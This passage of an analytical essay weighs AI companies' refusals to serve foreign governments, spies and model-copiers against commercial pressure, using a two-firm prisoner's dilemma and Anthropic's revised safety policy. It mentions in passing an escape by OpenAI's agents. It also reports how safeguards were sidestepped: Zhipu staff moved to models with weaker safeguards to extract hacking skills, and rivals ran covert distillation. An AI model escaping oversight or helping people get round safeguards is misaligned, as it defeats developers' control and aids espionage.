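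Developers of open models can also create a delay. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The precaution was welcome, but two weeks is too short for most repairs, and Anthropic's tests suggest that the safeguards were still weak.

### Where refused users go

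The clearest case of a user changing models is Zhipu's move away from Claude Fable 5 while preparing GLM-5.3. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff wanted to extract hacking skills and switched to two other models expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. One was another American laboratory's leading model, and the other was Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, which they used mainly to grade the first model's answers.

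Fable 5's safeguards therefore protected that model but didn't end the project. Nobody outside Zhipu knows whether GLM-5.3 would have been better with Fable's answers. Some of the misuse moved to a competitor's model, and Anthropic could only warn the competitor. The rest moved to an older model that Anthropic was still selling. A company can address misuse of its older models by adding its newer classifiers to them or by withdrawing the models, though this would harm honest customers who rely on them.

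Some foreign groups have used Claude despite the risk of being caught. GTG-1002, the Chinese state group that Anthropic caught in 2025, could have used a Chinese model without exposing its work to American investigators. The suspected Russian group GTG-20006 took the same risk. Both may have just liked Claude's programming tools, but their choice suggests that the alternatives were noticeably worse at the time. Nearly all of this activity came before GLM-5.3's weights were available, so a spy choosing a model today has less reason to take that risk.

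Users' choice of a Chinese model is weaker evidence than it seems that these models can substitute for Claude. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their users' requests to Claude, so users may have been content with "Kimi" or "DeepSeek" partly because Claude was writing some of the answers.

If one closed provider refuses to sell to a foreign government, the government can still get one of the best models available from another that will sell, and every provider can use this to justify selling. If all of them refuse, the government has to use an open-weight model that is several months behind. A refusal that achieves nothing alone can therefore still be necessary for a joint refusal to work. This gives companies a reason to share warnings and agree on minimum safeguards, but little reason to expect much from the first company to refuse.

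### States with and without their own developers

China can use models from its own developers. Beijing could have asked Zhipu for GLM-5.3's weights for an intelligence service before their public release, so the lag measured from release dates probably overstates China's delay. American restraint can still delay China's access to the newest abilities by some months, which can matter a lot during a crisis, but it can't prevent that access permanently as long as Chinese laboratories keep improving.

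Mali, like most states, can't train a frontier model and depends on what others sell or publish. If American companies refuse to serve such a state, its next best option is probably a Chinese open-weight model, so Moonshot's and Zhipu's decisions affect it as much as Anthropic's do. If China went ahead with limits on exporting its best models, and its developers stopped publishing them, refusals by American companies would matter much more to these states, although they would keep the copies they had already downloaded.

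These states also differ in how well they can use a weaker model. An experienced intelligence service can correct the model's mistakes, connect it to its own tools and retry failed tasks. An agency with few engineers relies more on the model, so a weaker one limits it more.

### Hacking, surveillance and influence

A company's restraint matters most for difficult hacking. A model that can write a complete browser exploit may let an agency into a network it couldn't enter before. Kimi K3 scored zero on such tasks, while the best closed models succeeded about half the time. Restraint matters much less for easy targets, since a model six months behind can also exploit unpatched systems and default passwords.

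Restraint does less to hinder surveillance, because several models could now do the programming that Claude did for the consultant who built Mali's platform. Zhipu says GLM-5.3 scored 66.9 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, up from 46.2 for GLM-5.2 two months earlier. Without Claude, the consultant might have taken some weeks longer and built a buggier system. That delay would have mattered to anyone the platform would have helped to arrest in those weeks, but the service would probably have got its platform eventually.

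One company's refusals probably make the least difference to influence operations. Models have written fluent posts and articles for years, and open models do it well enough for this purpose. These campaigns usually fail because hardly anyone reads what they publish, and a better model only partly solves that problem.

Pushing a propagandist or a secret policeman to a local model also stops the company from seeing what they are doing. OpenAI learned of a large Chinese effort to suppress dissent because a user edited status reports about it with ChatGPT. If the user had edited them with a downloaded model, OpenAI might never have learned of the effort. When a company finds such an account, a good approach is to watch it just long enough to identify the operation and warn its targets, refuse the harmful requests in the meantime, and then close it. Using this visibility as an excuse to keep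 serving abusers indefinitely would make the company a knowing participant.

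## Whether commercial pressure wears restraint down

A company may believe that refusing a customer would protect people and still not want to lose the revenue. Woodward and Rogoyski write that most frontier developers have more debt relative to their income than almost any other industry would tolerate. They also cite an internal Google memo, leaked in 2023, according to which neither Google nor its competitors had a "moat", a lasting advantage that stops rivals from catching up. A company in that position is tempted to sell to anyone who pays and to release each model as soon as it can.

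### What restraint costs a company

When a company refuses a customer, it knows roughly how much income it has lost, and its sales managers can name the contract that went to a competitor. It rarely finds out what the refusal prevented, such as the police tracking down a dissident.

When a filter wrongly blocks a request, it annoys a paying user, and paying users complain. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that two days after Claude Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, Anthropic was already changing course because critics objected to the quiet downgrading of certain requests. But a Ukrainian official whose emails a spy has copied usually doesn't know which model the spy used, so he can't complain to the AI company.

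A company that delays a release gives its rivals time to overtake it. If Zuckerberg is right about the value of a two-month lead, waiting 90 days for defenders to fix flaws could cost more than turning away most customers.

Checking customers is expensive too. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Running 29 Million Fake Queries to Clone Claude* argues that restricting access conflicts with the business of selling AI as a service, and that laboratories could spend as much on access controls and identity checks as on training. The spending forecast looks too high, but the conflict is real, because a provider that asks every customer for registration papers will lose some of them to one that asks only for a credit card.

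Commercial pressure can also distort a company's judgement of its own models. If its policy requires costly safeguards, or even a pause, once a model reaches a certain level of ability, the company has a reason to conclude from its own tests that the model hasn't got there yet. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, list this perverse incentive among the justifications for rewriting Anthropic's safety policy in 2026.

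### What restraint earns

AI companies have a strong legal reason to refuse some customers, because breaking sanctions or export controls can lead to large fines and criminal charges. But legal liability does much less to help victims of ordinary misuse. To win a lawsuit over email stolen by Russian intelligence, a Ukrainian drone maker would have to discover that the spies used an American model, prove that the theft depended on it, and persuade a court to hold the AI company responsible for the spies' crime.

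Government contracts can reward restraint or penalise it. The American government can favour suppliers that keep their models from its rivals, but it has also shut Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts because the company insisted on limits of its own.

Business customers want a provider that notices when someone steals their API keys, and the monitoring that detects this theft also detects spies. But they also dislike false alarms and don't want the provider to keep their data for long. A provider that wants their trust therefore has a reason to make its monitoring accurate, which doesn't always mean making it as strict as possible.

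Protection from copying is probably the strongest commercial incentive for restraint. Anthropic says that distillation lets a company imitate frontier abilities for a fraction of the development time and cost. When it released a new model during MiniMax's copying campaign, Anthropic saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Any developer that expects to be copied has a selfish reason to hunt for fraudulent accounts and to keep its best model off general sale.

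Employees can also push for restraint. Fortune (2026) reports that many OpenAI employees signed open letters supporting Anthropic's stance on safety limits before the two companies fell out over the Pentagon dispute. A company that competes fiercely for researchers can't easily ignore its staff, though it can still reject their advice.

### A two-firm example

The pressure to sell is greatest when a company expects its rivals to sell anyway. In an illustrative case, two firms, A and B, can sell to a foreign market worth 10 in total. If one or both sell there, the resulting misuse costs each firm 6, perhaps because customers lose trust in the whole industry.

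If only one firm sells, it takes the whole market and ends up with 10 − 6 = 4, while the firm that refused loses 6. If both sell, they split the market and each ends up with 5 − 6 = −1.

| | B refuses | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −6, B gets 4 |
| A sells | A gets 4, B gets −6 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

If B refuses, A gets 4 by selling and 0 by refusing. If B sells, A loses 1 by selling and 6 by refusing. Selling is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both sell and each loses 1, although each would have lost nothing if both had refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

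A large enough reward for refusing reverses the result. By refusing, A gives up 4 if B refuses and 5 if B sells, so a reward above 5 makes refusing better in both cases. With a reward of 4.5, A would refuse only if it trusted B to refuse too. The reward might be a government contract open only to suppliers that stay out of the market.

A fine of more than 5 for selling would work just as well and cost the government less, because nobody pays it if both firms obey. A rule that bars both firms from the market leaves each with 0 instead of −1, so both have a selfish reason to support it, even though neither wants to refuse alone.

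Now suppose a third supplier, which the rule doesn't bind, serves the market anyway and causes just as much misuse. If A and B refuse to sell, each loses 6. If they sell, the three suppliers split the market and each gets about 3.3 − 6 = −2.7. The rule therefore leaves A and B each about 3.3 worse off without preventing any misuse.

If the third supplier is instead weaker, so that its sales alone lower A's and B's payoffs by only 2 each, refusing together leaves each with −2, which is better than −2.7. Whether a joint refusal makes business sense therefore depends on how much worse the third supplier's model is.

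The example overstates the firms' motive for restraint, because most of the damage from misuse falls on dissidents and foreign ministries rather than on the firms. If each firm lost only 1 from misuse, each would get 4 if both sold and 0 if both refused, so they would have no reason to want a joint rule. A firm that was the only seller would get 9, so the reward for refusing would have to exceed 9. An agreement among companies can solve a problem that hurts them, but pressure to protect outsiders has to come from elsewhere.

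Real companies also compete repeatedly. A firm that breaks a joint refusal to sell gains 4 at first, but if its rival then starts selling too, the first firm loses 1 in every later round, which cancels the gain after four such rounds. This can deter patient firms from breaking the refusal if they can see what their rivals are doing, but Anthropic can't inspect OpenAI's customer list.

### What companies have given up

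Anthropic's ownership rule is the best-documented sacrifice. TRT World reports that Anthropic announced the rule in the same week it announced raising $13 billion from investors. If "low hundreds of millions of dollars" means $200 million to $300 million, the lost revenue equaled about 2% of the amount raised, which was significant but did not threaten the company.

Investors don't seem to have minded the rule. They valued Anthropic at $183 billion when it adopted the rule and at $965 billion by June 2026. The rule probably had little to do with that growth, but the company could clearly afford it.

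Competitors reacted as one would expect from the example. OpenAI and Google kept selling to some Chinese-owned firms. Within hours of Anthropic's announcement, Zhipu offered Claude users a kit for switching to its own GLM-4.5 model, with 20 million free tokens and a package at a fraction of Claude's price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. Alibaba had made a similar offer a year earlier, when OpenAI restricted access from China.

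Anthropic also says it turned away paying customers to stop distillation. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* describes the loss as several trillion tokens of paid traffic, and The Tribune reports that Anthropic called the revenue significant. The token count may make the loss sound bigger than it was. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a trillion tokens would bring in $10 million. Some of the accounts used stolen cards, so Anthropic might have had to refund part of the money anyway.

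Several honest developers also had to change their software to fit the new restrictions. A company trying only to please customers wouldn't have imposed them. But the restrictions protect Anthropic's product from cheaper copies, so they are weak evidence that it would inconvenience customers to protect strangers in other countries.

Companies readily refuse customers who are competitors. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms by using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* also reports that Anthropic had cut most of Windsurf's access two months earlier, when OpenAI was reportedly planning to buy the programming-tools company. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," said Anthropic's co-founder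 Jared Kaplan. Neither decision involved foreign governments, but both show that a provider can act quickly against a paying customer when it wants to.

Other companies' decisions also mix caution with self-interest:

| Decision | What the company gave up | A business reason to do it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI suspended Alibaba-affiliated users, June 2026 | Income from those users | They were suspected of copying its models |
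| OpenAI paused its largest planned training run, August 2026 | Time, while rivals kept working | Another escape by its agents could have been very costly |
| OpenAI gave only a few testers Astra's full cyber abilities, September 2026 | Sales to other security customers | Limited access can make a product look more valuable |
| Meta took 66 days to publish Muse Spark Open after promising it | Early users of the open model | It could sell access to its closed models in the meantime |
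| Google kept selling to Chinese firms' Singapore subsidiaries | Nothing | Income |

OpenAI's training pause is the most impressive of these, because a company that stops training falls behind on both its current product and its next one. Meta cites both security and performance for keeping its best models closed. OpenAI's argument that it can enforce its safeguards in Singapore is reasonable as long as it checks for misuse there.

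These cases give little evidence of how companies would treat a profitable customer that is neither a competitor nor under sanctions, such as the interior ministry of a friendly country. The closest example is Microsoft's decision to cut off some services to an Israeli defence unit, but it acted only after journalists had exposed the problem. Anthropic gave up more when it refused the Pentagon's terms, knowing it could lose the customer. That refusal is good evidence that a company can put a principle above a contract.

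### Money from the Gulf and from the stock market

Investors can put pressure on a company even if they never use its models. In July 2025, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff in an internal message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although this would "enrich dictators". He had previously argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

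The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes a message, obtained by WIRED, in which the CEO wrote that it was hard to run a company on the rule that its success must never help anyone bad. He called this a real downside and said he wasn't thrilled about it.

Taking investment from a government is different from selling it a model, because the investor earns a profit but doesn't get a tool for watching its critics. The danger is that a company will be more lenient with a government whose money it needs, or give its investors influence over security. Less than two months after the message, Anthropic barred firms under Chinese control because authoritarian governments can put pressure on companies. It would be inconsistent for Anthropic to worry about that pressure on its customers but ignore pressure from its own shareholders.

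Anthropic sought Gulf money, but in September 2026 it still published an account of a covert influence campaign that it linked to Emirati officials. This is some evidence that seeking the money didn't keep the company silent, since it chooses which cases to publish and could have left this one out to please Abu Dhabi. One published case doesn't rule out pressure elsewhere, so Anthropic should disclose any large holding by a foreign state and keep those investors out of decisions about misuse.

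Anthropic is preparing a stock market listing, which would bring in a different kind of investor. Once the shares trade, analysts will compare its revenue with its rivals' every quarter. They and the managers who hold shares will easily notice any market the company refuses to sell in.

A stock market listing also encourages restraint in some ways. A listed company must tell investors about serious risks to its business, and it can face lawsuits if it misleads them. This gives it a reason to investigate misuse that could cause a scandal.

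Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. That gives them some legal protection if they turn down a lucrative customer, but people abroad can't compel them to do so, because only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty.

### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous models. The policy implied that Anthropic would stop training or releasing such models if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

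Anthropic gave other reasons. It had hoped clear test results would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models came out before such studies finished. Meanwhile, American politics had shifted towards competitiveness, and no single company could put in place some of the safeguards Anthropic had in mind.

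Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point to an escape clause that in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless developer. The next version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another company was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused.

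The new policy replaces the general promise with narrower ones that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and release until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case of that kind | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay if it can't |
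| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The promise about competitors with strong protection is like one firm in the two-firm example offering to refuse if the other refuses. If both firms made that offer and could check each other, neither could become the lone seller, so they would be choosing between 0 each and −1 each. Such an offer improves on a promise that nobody expects a company to keep.

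But the offer's conditions are hard to meet. It applies to models that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and Anthropic needs strong evidence about every competitor that has such a model or soon will. According to the policy, Anthropic will often lack that evidence, so a single secretive competitor is enough to release it from the promise.

The policy is also aimed at catastrophes, so it barely addresses most misuse by foreign governments. The 2026 version removed references to cyber operations, although they had never been a formal category. Surveillance and espionage fall mainly under Anthropic's usage rules, which the company can enforce without waiting for anyone else.

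Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguards. If it now justifies going ahead largely by pointing to its rivals' risks, it must explain how its protections compare with theirs. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must also approve the risk report in such cases. These requirements make it harder to cite competition without good reason.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that honesty about the limits was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding the new reports. This is a serious concern because eleven companies adopted similar policies after Anthropic's first one, and others could follow its lead in weakening them too.

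### How companies can act together

Sharing threat intelligence is the easiest form of cooperation. A warning about a fraudulent network takes little effort to send, and each recipient can check its own accounts and decide what to do. Companies have more reason to share warnings about the copying of their models, which hurts them all, than about a police force that watches dissidents. Agreements to share intelligence should therefore cover both kinds of warning.

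Rivalry makes it harder for AI companies to cooperate. During the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called public statements by OpenAI's Sam Altman "straight up lies" in a memo that leaked, then apologised for its tone. Fortune reports that Altman made indirect criticisms too. Investigators at the two companies can still exchange technical evidence, but an agreement is fragile if it depends on the chief executives believing each other.

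Common standards make companies' promises easier to compare. A standard might require every provider to check who owns a large customer, search for misuse across accounts and act on serious warnings within a day. It should set a minimum and leave companies free to do more. If every company had to agree to each change, the one with the weakest safeguards could block stricter requirements.

Someone then has to check that companies follow the standard. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of its risk reports only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information a safety researcher would need. A separate yearly review asks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. Williams and Freund say the company will be "grading its own homework" in the meantime.

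The policy does set sensible terms for choosing reviewers. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation shouldn't depend entirely on work from such companies. Reviewers with that independence could also check whether OpenAI and Anthropic follow their published rules on foreign customers, without showing either company the other's customer list. That would supply the information missing from the two-firm example.

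Competition law limits what companies may agree among themselves. The American Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union has a similar ban. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to refuse to serve Alibaba, Alibaba could call the agreement an illegal boycott by competitors.

A good motive might not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree on whom to refuse. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe work. A company takes less legal risk if it chooses its customers independently and publishes its reasons. Exchanging technical warnings is also much less risky than agreeing on refusals, and companies may jointly ask the government for a law.

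### Binding law and a joint slowdown

A law that binds every supplier removes the worst part of the prisoner's dilemma, because no company has to fear that a competitor will take the customer it refuses. Anthropic's policy says that third parties should ideally govern all relevant developers, and that countries should harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. Williams and Freund reply that, by Anthropic's own reasoning, it should push harder for regulation.

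California, New York and the European Union have begun to require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. These laws make broken promises easier to spot, but they don't specify whether a company should serve a foreign police force. Lawmakers could usefully require companies to investigate credible reports of state misuse and cut off service if the reports prove true. American or European law still wouldn't bind Zhipu, so lawmakers should concentrate on abilities that Zhipu's open models don't yet have.

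Some company leaders also want a way to slow development together. In early 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators, according to Semafor. Their argument has some merit, but it also suits the companies, because it lets each one continue until somebody else acts. A company that is serious about slowing down should say in advance what it would do if its competitors agreed, and what evidence it would accept.

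A joint slowdown would help most against hacking, by giving defenders time to fix their backlog of flaws. It would do almost nothing about surveillance systems like the one in Mali, because governments can build those with existing models.

If American companies alone slowed down, Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. Their open models were recently about six or seven months behind American models in hacking, so an American pause of that length could close most of the gap. Catching up might take longer if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying new American models.

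Including China would be difficult. Amodei has also called for the United States to curb China's AI capabilities, so Chinese companies have reason to suspect that any slowdown he supports is meant to keep them behind. A narrow agreement has a better chance. Both governments have cited attacks through advanced models as a reason for export controls, so they could start by agreeing on tests and release conditions for models capable of such attacks.
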